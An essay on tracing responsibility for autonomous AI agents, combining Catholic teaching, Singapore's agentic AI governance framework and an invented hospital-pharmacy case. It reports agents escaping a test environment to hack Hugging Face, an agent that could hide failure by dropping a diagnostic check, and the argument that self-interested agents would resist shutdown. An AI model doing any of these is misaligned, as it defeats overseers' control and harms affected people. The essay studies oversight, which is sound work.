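# Can responsibility for what autonomous AI agents do still be traced to people?

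## AI agents and the different meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, using tools and accounts, with little step-by-step instruction. Companies and public bodies now give agents work that employees used to do, such as writing software, managing scientific computations and handling security alerts. When an agent does this work badly, it is less obvious whom to ask about it than when an employee does. The Catholic Church's answer, set out in recent papal texts, is that responsibility for what AI does rests with people, and that those people must be identifiable at every stage. But an agent can work for days, hand parts of its task to other agents and produce a result nobody expected. Whether the Church's answer holds in such cases depends partly on how agents work and partly on what "responsible" means, because the word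 has at least five different meanings.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model can only write, so engineers build an ordinary program around it, called a scaffold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the scaffold gives the model tools and manages a loop. In a typical loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes its next step, such as a request to open a file or place an order. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. The loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or text.

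An agent's tools determine how much it can change in the world. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a large shared computer. It can read the error logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. It could make the job finish by, for example, loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic check that keeps raising the alarm. Either change would meet the stated goal but might hide evidence that the scientists need. The agent could do this without malice or a malfunction. An agent that could only summarise the logs could not have done this damage, so whoever hands over the credentials has already decided how much harm a bad step can do.

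A call to a language model often carries nothing over from the previous call, so developers create memory by storing notes, files and earlier steps outside the model. DeBardeleben points out that an agent's persistence usually comes from this surrounding infrastructure. An agent that has "been working since March" is therefore a long series of separate calls, held together by records and software that belong to some organisation. Those records and software may be the only things that last for the whole job.

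An agent with a broad goal can also break it into pieces and give a piece to another agent, called a sub-agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that whoever delegates a task must also assign authority and responsibility for it, and that most current systems do this badly because they split up tasks by simple fixed rules. Agents may also deal with one another as equals, and an agent can delegate to a human. A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which a task and the authority for it pass.

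When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents complete 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Those hours measure how hard the task is and are a poor guide to how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

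Agents can finish much longer tasks in tests whose answers can be checked automatically. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that the newest models can finish test tasks that take a person about a working week, though none could design an evaluation that METR's staff judged good enough to use. Performance varies even within one workplace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in another area. For people supervising an agent, a good record on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

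It is no longer unusual for AI agents to run for days. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed the individual steps, but people created the conditions for them. DeBardeleben rejects the description of a model that "went rogue" because OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had weakened its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed.

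Most agents involve two kinds of organisation: a developer, which trains the AI model or builds an agent product on it, and a deployer, which uses the agent for its own purposes. They can be the same company, as they were in the Hugging Face incident, but a hospital or bank will usually buy its agent from another company. The people behind the agent may then work for firms connected only by a contract.

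### Five things that "responsible" can mean

The different meanings of responsibility are easiest to see in a case without AI. A driver employed by a bakery glances at her phone on her delivery round and knocks a cyclist off his bicycle.

The driver is responsible in the sense that she *caused* the injury. This is the most minimal meaning and carries no judgement, since even a storm can be responsible for a fallen tree. She was also responsible before the injury because she *held a role*. Her job was to drive the van safely, just as the bakery manager's job was to keep it in repair. This kind of responsibility concerns what a person is expected to do from now on, and it exists even when nothing goes wrong.

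She is *to blame* as well. Blame is moral fault, and it requires that the person acted freely and either knew what she was doing or was at fault for not knowing. She knew that phones distract drivers and could have left hers alone. Accountability here means a duty *to answer*, under which an identified person or body has to explain a decision, face challenge over it and remedy the harm. The driver owes the cyclist an explanation, and so does the bakery, which may have to say whether its delivery schedule left drivers time to stop and read a message. Liability is a legal duty *to pay* or otherwise make good the harm. In many legal systems it falls on the employer when an employee injures someone through carelessness at work, even if the employer chose the driver well, trained her and forbade phones in the van.

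So far the driver is responsible in most senses. But suppose her phone had stayed in her bag and the brakes had failed because the manager had twice put off servicing the van to save money, while telling her it was done. She still caused the injury, in the sense that she was driving the van that hit the cyclist. The manager is now to blame, despite being nowhere near the road, and the bakery still pays. Or suppose she had the first seizure of her life at the wheel. Then nobody is to blame, and whether anyone pays depends on the country, since some countries make the keeper of a vehicle pay regardless of fault. The cyclist can still reasonably expect somebody from the bakery to come and tell him what happened.

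When people argue about AI, they overlook that someone may still have to answer for what an agent did even if no one is to blame. They also overlook that an insurer can pay without anyone explaining what happened, so a payment does not show that anyone has answered for it.

An AI agent fits this scheme badly. It can cause things, and it can hold a role in a weak sense, since people assign it tasks and limits, but the rest of the scheme applies poorly. DeBardeleben gives the clearest account of why, under the name "accountability asymmetry", using "accountability" more narrowly than the definition above to mean consequences that reach the actor's own future. A human operator knows that misusing authority may mean losing a job, a professional licence or even liberty. An agent has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but these repairs put no pressure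 on the agent when it selects an action. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. An agent can produce a fluent account of why it did something, but it cannot compensate anybody with its own money, and it has nothing at stake when someone challenges the account.

This argument assumes nothing about whether AI systems are conscious, but it does depend on how they are currently built. One might object that future agents could care about their own continued operation or reputation, so that penalties would work on them. DeBardeleben grants that this is possible but doubts that it would help, because an agent with a strong interest in its own survival would also have a reason to resist shutdown and hide its defects. Another objection is that none of this is new, since society already holds the makers and users of autopilots and medical devices responsible, and nobody has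 looked for accountability in the devices themselves. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, but argues that an organisation's liability takes effect only after the harm unless the organisation limits beforehand what the agent may do and arranges for evidence to be kept for later review.

If the last three meanings of responsibility apply to people, the remaining difficulty is finding the right people. Traceability means being able to get from an agent's action, or its result, to identifiable people who must answer for it. Philosophers have described two ways this can fail.

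The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contribute a little to an outcome. Each can truthfully say that their own part would have done no harm alone.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should bear responsibility, but no one fairly can. The usual argument that AI creates such gaps is that the people involved could neither foresee nor control what the system did.

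Many hands and a responsibility gap can look alike, since in both cases an injured person asks who was responsible and gets no name. But they call for different remedies. Many hands makes it hard to divide up responsibility that exists, while a gap would mean that some of the responsibility does not exist. The seizure at the wheel comes close to a gap in blame, but it does not remove or shift the duty to answer for what happened. Much of the dispute about AI agents is about whether their unexpected actions are like that seizure.

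### An invented case: the hospital pharmacy

The following case is invented, though no single element of it is far-fetched.

A hospital's chief pharmacist authorises an AI agent to buy medicines for 90 days. Its goal is to keep the pharmacy stocked while spending less on drugs that expire on the shelf. It has a login to the ordering system, a budget and access to the stock records. The hospital is the deployer, and the developer is a software company that sells the same product to other hospitals. A purchasing officer reviews the agent's alerts but does not otherwise follow its work. Tomašev and colleagues would class this as event-triggered monitoring, as opposed to continuous or periodic checks. Its weakness is that nothing prompts the officer to look at anything the agent hasn't flagged.

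Over the 90 days the agent takes 12,000 actions, or about 133 a day. Most are trivial, such as reading a stock level or comparing two prices. It gets demand estimates from a forecasting sub-agent and arranges deliveries by exchanging messages with a supplier's agent. The hospital has no authority over the supplier's agent, which acts for a different company. The delegation chain therefore runs from the chief pharmacist to the purchasing agent to the forecasting sub-agent. The supplier's agent is outside this chain but can affect the result.

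One of the 12,000 actions cancels a standing order for a drug. No one at the hospital asked for the cancellation. The drug later runs out and stays out of stock for five days, and the hospital postpones treatments.

Several explanations would fit these facts. The forecast may have been too low. The supplier's agent may have offered a replacement delivery that never came, or the instruction to reduce waste may have led the purchasing agent to treat a standing order as a possible saving. An alert may have gone out, and the purchasing officer, who had many others to get through, may have closed it. Cancelling the order may also have looked harmless at the time. Tomašev and colleagues sort delegated tasks by how far people can undo their effects, and want tighter limits on the irreversible ones. A cancelled order is hard to place on that scale because a phone call might restore it the same afternoon,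 but perhaps not once the supplier has sold the stock to someone else.

The five meanings apply to this case as follows. The purchasing agent's action helped cause the shortage, and the forecast or the supplier's agent may have contributed too. The chief pharmacist had the role of keeping medicines available long before there was an agent, and the purchasing officer had the narrower role of reading alerts. Blame depends on facts not yet given, including whether the chief pharmacist knew that the agent could cancel standing orders, and whether the officer received five alerts a day or five hundred. The duty to pay might fall on the hospital, the developer or the supplier, depending on the law and their contracts.

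A patient whose treatment was postponed still would not know whom to ask. The hospital could reply that the system made an error, but that would identify a cause without mentioning any of the people who chose the system, set its limits or were supposed to watch it. If the Catholic principle is right, the patient is owed more than that, and the question is then who is answerable and for what.

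## What Catholic teaching requires

The Catholic claim that people must answer for what AI does comes from a few texts that two popes and several Vatican offices have issued since 2020. These texts differ in authority. Most of their examples involve AI that advises or classifies people, so applying the texts to an agent like the hospital's takes some interpretation.

### The texts and their authority

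In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, sponsored the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement of principles for companies and governments to sign. In a June 2024 speech on AI, Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries that people should never let a machine choose to take a human life.

In January 2025 the Vatican published a fuller treatment, *Antiqua et Nova*, a Note from its departments (dicasteries) for doctrine and for culture and education. They wrote it mainly for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers and bishops, but hoped for a wider audience.

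Leo XIV gave the principle its most authoritative form in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, and JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* counts encyclicals among the most significant documents a pope can issue. Cummins (2026) observes in *How I Learned to Fear AI* that Leo did not claim infallibility in it. Leo addressed the encyclical to all people of goodwill, so at least part of the argument has to work for readers who don't share his faith. He also conceded in paragraph 98 that anything written about AI may soon be out of date. A Catholic can therefore accept the moral principle and still think the pope has a technical detail wrong.

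On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in a speech to AI researchers and other experts. The Pontifical Academy for Life sponsored the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, 2026). In the speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he recalled Francis's warning to the G7 and made five points, each with references to the encyclical.

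A speech of this kind ranks below an encyclical, but the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met in the 1960s, listed repetition among the signs of how firmly a pope means something. By that measure Leo means this firmly, because Fortune (2026) reported that he had called for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight in August, and he used almost the same words as in no. 106 of the encyclical.

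### Why a machine cannot take over the responsibility

The principle depends on a claim about moral agents, where "agent" has its older philosophical meaning of someone who acts, not its software meaning. In no. 39 of the Note, the Vatican describes a moral agent as a subject who decides freely, guided by conscience, and accepts the consequences. Humans, unlike machines, meet this description. It follows, in no. 44, that only persons have full moral causality, so it must be possible to identify the persons responsible for what an AI system does.

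Leo XIV gives the same reason in no. 99, where he says that AI systems have no moral conscience because they do not judge good and evil, grasp the ultimate meaning of a situation or bear responsibility for consequences. He allows that they often surpass people in speed and computing capacity, but his point is that a system could keep improving at its tasks indefinitely without acquiring a conscience.

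*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the argument at greater length. The book is by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a group of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists whom a Vatican office brought together. It is scholarship, not official teaching. In the foreword to the group's previous book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Vatican official compared that book to a working document for discussion.

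Following Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture holds that a free act needs both intellect and will. A person has to understand the act and see some good in it with the intellect, then carry it out with the will. The will can fail, as when people know what is right but fear or laziness keeps them from doing it. A free act is therefore neither the output of a calculation nor a random event.

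The group add that people deliberate about their goals as well as how to reach them. People go on hunger strike and adopt children, neither of which does much for their own survival or reproduction. An AI system, by contrast, works out the means to a goal that somebody else has set. The group argue that a self-driving car that veers onto a side road is still following its programming, even if its complexity makes it hard to trace the turn to particular code or data.

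This is of limited help with the hospital's agent. The hospital set the goal of reducing waste, but cancelling the standing order was a choice of means, and most of the harm an agent can do comes from the means it uses. Knowing who set the goal does not settle who is responsible for a step towards it that nobody had thought of. Settling that requires a further idea from the Catholic texts, that people are responsible for the power they hand over.

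Some of the group's supporting claims are also weak. The group writes that an AI system cannot refuse a task that its developers programmed it to perform. But developers train models to refuse some requests, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had deliberately weakened that tendency. The group could reply that developers put the refusals there too. It also relies on arguments that language models have no obvious way to perform logical inference and are far from handling abstract knowledge, but current models do much of what those arguments ruled out. A principle meant to last shouldn't depend on what AI cannot do yet. The Vatican itself wavers on whether AI's limits are permanent. In no. 32 of the Note, it writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, but in no. 39 it denies AI moral agency without a time limit.

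A more durable part of the group's argument is that an AI system has no inner grasp of what its words and actions are about. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who cannot read Chinese sits in a sealed room and answers questions in Chinese by looking up the right characters in a reference book. People outside would wrongly believe that someone in the room understood Chinese. This will not persuade materialists, nor will it persuade functionalists, who define mental states by the role they play. The group know this and spend several pages arguing that such theories hide what is distinctive about people.

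Much of the principle would survive even if the group lost that dispute. DeBardeleben reached a similar practical conclusion from the fact that penalties put no pressure on an agent, without assuming anything about consciousness. Even if the hospital's agent had a conscience, the hospital would still have to answer for putting it to work, just as it answers for its employees, who have consciences too. The denial of machine agency matters mainly because it stops people from handing all their responsibility to the system.

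In no. 198, Leo XIV wants developers to instil values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible. But he rejects the idea that such a system, being more consistent than people, could take over moral judgement.

In the October address, Leo XIV applies this reasoning to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He adds the practical objection that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity". In *Report from the Vatican*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) reproduces the English text quoted here and endorses it.

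The practical objection to giving AI systems legal status is stronger than the objection that they lack a conscience. Companies are legal persons, and nobody thinks they have a conscience, so the lack of one cannot by itself settle the matter. In no. 46 of the Note, the Vatican even wants the law to hold "all legal entities" accountable for their use of AI, which would include companies. But a company has directors and staff whom a court can summon. If an AI system had its own legal status, the people behind it could blame the system and avoid answering for what it did. Defenders of the idea are mostly concerned with compensating victims, which is a different problem from finding someone to answer to them.

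### Six requirements

Together, the texts amount to six requirements. Neither the Vatican nor the pope provides tests for them, so the last column of the table gives one possible way to check each.

| Requirement | Source | Applies to | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people answer at every stage | Vatican, no. 44; Leo XIV, no. 105 | All AI | An outsider can find out who answers for what before anything goes wrong |
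| Ultimate responsibility stays with human decision-makers | Vatican, no. 44 | All AI | For each kind of decision there is a person who had the authority to arrange it differently |
| Users answer for the power they delegate | Vatican, no. 46 | All AI | Whoever set the system to work can state what it had the power to do |
| People can challenge decisions and obtain a remedy for harm | Leo XIV, nos. 104–105 | All AI, above all where it affects rights and opportunities | A complaint reaches someone who can change the decision |
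| Investigators can reconstruct how a decision came about | Leo XIV, no. 200 | Systems that armed forces use in war | An investigator can retrace the steps and find the people involved |
| People do not delegate certain decisions | Leo XIV, nos. 198 and 200 | Lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions | The system cannot take such a step until a person has decided on it |

"Every stage" is ambiguous. Leo XIV means the stages of a system's life, and he lists those who design and develop it, those who use it and those who rely on it for concrete decisions. For the hospital, that might be a dozen people. The Vatican refers instead to each stage of the decision-making process. If that meant every step an agent takes, someone would have to answer separately for each of the 12,000 actions, and there would be little point in having the agent. A more sensible requirement is that someone answers for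 each kind of decision the agent can make, including kinds nobody thought to list.

The duties of the named people are clearer. In no. 105, Leo XIV wants it to be possible to identify who must justify a decision, who monitors it, who can contest it if necessary and who repairs any harm. One person should not do all of this, since whoever has to justify a decision is badly placed to challenge it. The October address similarly calls for independent oversight so that others can examine decisions about AI, though the pope was thinking mainly of international institutions. At the hospital, the chief pharmacist can justify the use of the agent and the purchasing officer monitors it, but nobody yet has the job of hearing a patient's challenge.

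The pope writes in no. 104 that a system which excludes people and gives them no way to appeal already contradicts human dignity, even if its users have good intentions. He has in mind the decisions he lists in no. 102, about jobs, credit, public services and reputation. The hospital's patients are in a different position because nobody judged them unworthy of treatment. They learn of the cancelled order only when the drug has run out, and by then an appeal is of little use. They need a remedy, which might mean finding the drug elsewhere.

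In no. 200 the pope distinguishes accountability from blame, and none of these paragraphs contains the claim that someone is always to blame. The four requirements that apply to all AI mostly concern the duty to answer and to put things right, and the hospital could meet all of them after a shortage that was nobody's fault. So an AI harm that is nobody's fault does not by itself refute the principle.

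### Who decided to cancel the order?

Ultimate responsibility is easy to locate when AI gives advice. If a bank's system recommends against a loan and a loan officer turns the applicant down, the officer made the decision. Much of the Catholic discussion assumes a case like this. In no. 46 the Vatican writes of people who use AI for a task "and follow its results", and in no. 105 the pope has in mind people who rely on AI for their own decisions.

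The agent cancelled the order itself and moved on to its next action, without anyone at the hospital acting on a result it had produced. So either no person decided to cancel the order, or the person who decided was whoever allowed an agent to cancel orders.

The principle can cover agents only on the latter reading. No. 46 gives that reading good support, since the Vatican there holds users ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. The decision to delegate is then the one that counts. The chief pharmacist never chose to cancel this order, but did authorise the agent, perhaps without noticing that its login let it cancel any order.

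A problem with this reading is that the more an agent can do, the more general a person's admission of responsibility becomes. "I let it manage the stock" is much less specific than "I cancelled the order". In the extreme case, a chief executive answers for everything because they once approved a contract, and a patient learns very little from that. The requirement has some force only if people who delegate have to say in advance which powers they are handing over. Otherwise their responsibility is real but too vague for anyone to question them about it.

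The person who delegates may also know little about how the product works. The Vatican holds that responsibility begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and that users share it. The Note gives no rule for dividing this responsibility, although Catholic moral theology has long had rules for people who contribute to a wrong that others commit.

### Decisions that people may not delegate

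Francis's 2024 rule covered decisions to take a human life. In no. 198 of the encyclical, Leo XIV extends the ban to "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions". The phrase comes from a passage on weapons, and he presumably meant decisions about as grave as killing, but he doesn't say so. Taken literally, it would cover much of what agents do, since a sent email can't be unsent and a deleted file may be unrecoverable.

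Hospitals make many grave decisions that don't involve weapons. Cancelling the only available supply of a drug that keeps patients alive might be one, though cancelling an order that the supplier would reinstate on request clearly is not. The same command in the ordering system does both, so the hospital would have to sort its drugs beforehand and prevent the agent from cancelling orders for some of them.

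The October address is harder to interpret. Leo XIV first says that people must never delegate certain decisions. He then requires that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", in the English version. But a person can oversee a decision that someone else makes, so requiring oversight does not rule out delegation. The Italian version uses *controllo*, which can mean control or checking, while the English text of no. 200 of the encyclical refers to "control" over decisions to use lethal force. In one example, the English version of the address refers to a person on a target list, but the Italian refers to a person on a list of suspects, which could be a police matter.

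The texts are most consistent if read as setting two requirements. A person must make the decision to use lethal force. For other decisions about life and freedom, a person must know enough about what the system is doing, and have enough power over it, to stop it in time. This is an interpretation, and a stricter one is possible.

The rule also applies outside armies. *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments* (Hale, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the pope told specialists in public administration from the International Institute of Administrative Sciences that people were already entrusting decisions about human life to machines and that this was a serious problem.

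Leo XIV asks for more in war. In no. 199, he requires a chain of responsibility that is verifiable as well as identifiable, and that includes those who train and authorise the technology along with those who design and employ it. He also says that speed and efficiency must never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision. This condition is awkward for AI agents, since speed is one of the main reasons to use them. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a strike may be identifiable but have no real chance to judge it.

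### Does someone have to be able to explain the system?

In no. 45 of the Note, the Vatican admits that AI systems sometimes follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct. Leo XIV goes further in no. 98, writing that developers "cultivate" today's systems more than they build them and that the computations inside are still unknown to science. If people could be responsible for an AI system only when someone could explain how it reached its result, nobody could be responsible for the systems now in use.

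In no. 105 of the encyclical, the pope writes that opaque processes make it harder to assign responsibility and correct errors, and he presents accountability as the response. On this account, a system's opacity is a reason to identify the people responsible in advance. The encyclical does not require anyone to understand how the system works before holding people accountable, just as we can ask a driver why she looked at her phone without understanding how her brain works.

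The comparison with the driver is limited, because she can say what she was doing and an investigator can test her account. As DeBardeleben noted, an agent has nothing at stake in the account it gives, so the people who must justify its decision will need something better than that account.

The model's internal computation may be beyond anyone's understanding, but people can explain what the agent did and what information and permissions it had, provided that someone kept the records. They can also explain the decisions they made before the agent acted. The chief pharmacist may not know why the model produced an instruction to cancel the order, but can be expected to know why the agent had the power to cancel it, what tests the agent had passed and what was supposed to catch a bad cancellation. If there are no good answers to these questions, even a perfect theory of neural networks would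 not provide them.

Not knowing the agent's internal process is still a problem, because if the hospital cannot find out why the agent cancelled this order, it cannot be sure that the agent won't do the same with another drug next month. The Vatican asks in no. 46 for algorithms that are transparent in their operation, but according to the pope's own account of current systems, nobody can fully provide that. The hospital can reduce the risk without explaining the error, either by taking away the agent's power to cancel orders or by requiring a person to approve each cancellation.

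In no. 200, the pope requires all systems used in war to guarantee that decisions can be retraced and reconstructed. If this included the internal computation, it would rule out every current language model for any military use, including logistics. But his stated purpose is to prevent accountability and blame from being shifted onto "the machine", and a reliable record of actions and human decisions should be enough for that. In the same paragraph, he also forbids people to delegate the decision to use lethal force to opaque or automated processes. Since no. 98 describes all current AI as opaque in this sense, a better record would not make any current system acceptable for that decision.

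A more serious tension concerns how much blame people can bear. The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture holds that nobody can choose something they do not know about. The group uses this account of free action to show that a machine is not a moral agent, but the account also limits the blame a human user can bear. If the chief pharmacist could not have known that the agent might cancel the order, then the pharmacist did not freely choose the cancellation, and neither did the agent, which cannot choose freely at all. The Catechism, the Church's summary of its doctrine, separately addresses effects that nobody foresaw. The requirements guarantee that someone has to answer for the shortage, but they leave open whether anyone is at fault.

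The pope could reply that the hospital should not have used such an agent. In the October address, Leo XIV says people's responsibilities include rejecting some applications, and he values a reliable system above a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. On that view, the principle is a condition for using AI, so a case in which nobody can trace responsibility violates the principle but does not disprove it.

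This makes the principle hard to refute, but following it could require major sacrifices. If no organisation could meet the requirements for agents that run for months, the principle would forbid such agents, however useful they were. The Vatican expects the problem to get worse, warning in no. 45 that people may become less able to control AI as models become more capable of learning independently.

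### People who are able to judge

The main contribution of the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture is its account of what AI does to human agency. The group argues that multitasking, stress and sudden demands for a quick response push people away from deliberation and back into habit. The argument appears in a chapter on manipulative design, but it applies equally to a purchasing officer who has hundreds of alerts to close before lunch. The officer remains a moral agent in the full Catholic sense, with a conscience and free will, but has almost no opportunity to use either on any particular alert.

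The group also worry about lost skills. People who let an app translate or navigate for them can lose the ability to do it themselves. An officer who has not placed a drug order in two years may no longer notice anything odd about a cancelled one, even with time to review it. The Vatican similarly warns users in no. 46 against depending too much on AI for their decisions.

Naming someone is therefore not enough to meet the requirement of identifiable people. The hospital could list the officer as responsible for monitoring and give that name to an outsider who asked, but the officer might have had neither the time nor the knowledge to prevent the shortage.

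## Naming accountable people and keeping their oversight real

For the purchasing officer's oversight to be real, the hospital has to decide before the agent places its first order who sets the agent's goal, who may widen its powers, which actions need a person's approval and who can stop it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives detailed but non-binding advice on these decisions in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry called the January version the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

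### Decisions to make before the agent starts

IMDA has an organisation's leaders choose the agent's goals, what it may be used for and which data it may see. At the hospital, that means the chief pharmacist. The agent's two aims, keeping the pharmacy stocked and reducing waste, will sometimes conflict, so the chief pharmacist has to decide which comes first. Otherwise, it will depend on how the model happens to weigh the two aims for each order.

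IMDA's rule of thumb for widening an agent's powers is that people should not give it permissions they do not hold themselves. This rule would not have prevented the shortage, because a chief pharmacist is allowed to cancel any order. IMDA's stricter principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the tools and data its task requires, would have helped more. An agent that restocks shelves must be able to place orders, but it needs permission to cancel standing orders only if somebody has decided that cancelling them is part of the job.

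Users can also widen an agent's powers without any manager hearing of it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either bypassed these checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The hospital would have to reserve such settings for the chief pharmacist, and it could make permissions expire. IMDA describes a coding agent at the Chinese company Tencent that must ask permission again in each new session before editing files.

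IMDA recommends requiring human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Its best worked example is Dayos, a software company that put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The hospital could sort cancellations the same way, by whether the drug has a substitute and how many days of stock remain. It could also bar the agent from handling some of them at all, as the Catholic texts would require for the gravest.

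People can supervise an agent in ways other than approving its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

Whatever limits the hospital sets, IMDA advises enforcing them in software as well as in the agent's written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". If the ordering system rejects every cancellation that lacks a pharmacist's sign-off, the limit holds even when the agent misreads its instructions.

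Giving someone the power to stop the agent is easier than making that power useful. IMDA wants organisations to have a procedure for taking an agent offline, and to block actions by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. But stopping a hospital's purchasing agent also stops it from ordering medicines. Whoever switches it off needs colleagues who still know how to do the ordering and can take over that afternoon. IMDA treats the loss of such skills as a business continuity risk, and in a hospital it is also a risk to patients.

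### One accountable person or several?

If the hospital makes the chief pharmacist answerable for everything the agent does, patients know whom to ask, and that person has the authority to change the arrangement. But one senior person cannot know everything relevant, such as how the developer tested the product or what last Tuesday's alerts looked like.

The alternative is to spread duties among the people who have the knowledge. IMDA lists model developers, platform providers, suppliers of tools, builders of the finished system, deployers and end users, and it divides the deployer's duties among leaders, product teams, security teams and users. This matches each duty to someone who can perform it, but it leaves some decisions assigned to no one. For example, the developer of the hospital's agent chose a default threshold for raising alerts, the hospital's IT staff could have changed it,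 and the purchasing officer has to deal with the result. If nobody was made responsible for the threshold, all three can truthfully say that setting it was someone else's job.

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, combined the two approaches for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, a "use case owner" remains accountable for using the system responsibly and for ensuring human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the builders design and monitor the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. This seems the best of the three arrangements, since an outsider has one person to approach, and that person can call on others who each answer for a specific part. But PwC's case is an easy one because the specialists' check comes before a draft has any effect, whereas the hospital's agent acts first. IMDA describes how PwC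 divided the work but gives no evidence of how well the arrangement performs.

The hospital would need two further safeguards. The first is independent review. DeBardeleben proposes that in AI systems, the process that suggests an action should never be its only approver and auditor, and the rule is just as sensible for people. If the chief pharmacist gets the credit for lower spending, somebody else should check whether the savings did any harm. The second safeguard is the contract with the developer. IMDA advises deployers to set out each party's obligations in it, to ask for features such as logs of the agent's actions, and to give the agent less to do if the supplier can't provide them.

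Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers, deployers and users should share the work of overseeing agents, but that nearly all of it now falls on users. Companies tell users to review and double-check, but mostly don't give them the means to do so.

On paper, European law goes further than Singapore's guidance, because the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against over-trusting the system, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that buys stock may not count as high-risk, so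 a European hospital would for now mostly decide for itself how to oversee one. Mitchell and colleagues also complain that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can do it at each decision.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what separates real control from the appearance of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two conditions that designers can aim for, tracking and tracing. They treat both as necessary but don't claim they are sufficient together. The conditions adapt an idea from the philosophy of free will called "guidance control". Roughly, people have guidance control over an action when it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of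 deciding responds to reasons.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its situation. The hospital wants to cut waste to have more money for treating patients, so it would never want to save money by cancelling a drug that patients need and that has no substitute. An agent that cancels the order may have followed its written goal exactly, but it has failed to track the hospital's reasons. If nobody gave it data on substitutes, it may also have failed to track the relevant facts.

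The tracking condition does not require a person to approve each step. An agent could meet it while taking 12,000 unsupervised actions, and could fail it despite asking the officer's permission every time, if the officer agreed to everything. Tracking therefore suits long runs better than any rule that counts approvals.

The difficulty is knowing whether an agent satisfies it. The hospital could replay last year's orders in a copy of the ordering system, include several drugs without substitutes and see which ones the agent cancels. This test would catch some failures, but only in situations someone thought to include. Whose reasons the agent should track is also unclear when the finance director, the chief pharmacist and the developer want different things. Someone has to rank those reasons beforehand, which is another argument for settling the goal properly at the start.

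Tracing requires always being able to link an outcome to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must properly understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it, so naming someone without that understanding is not enough.

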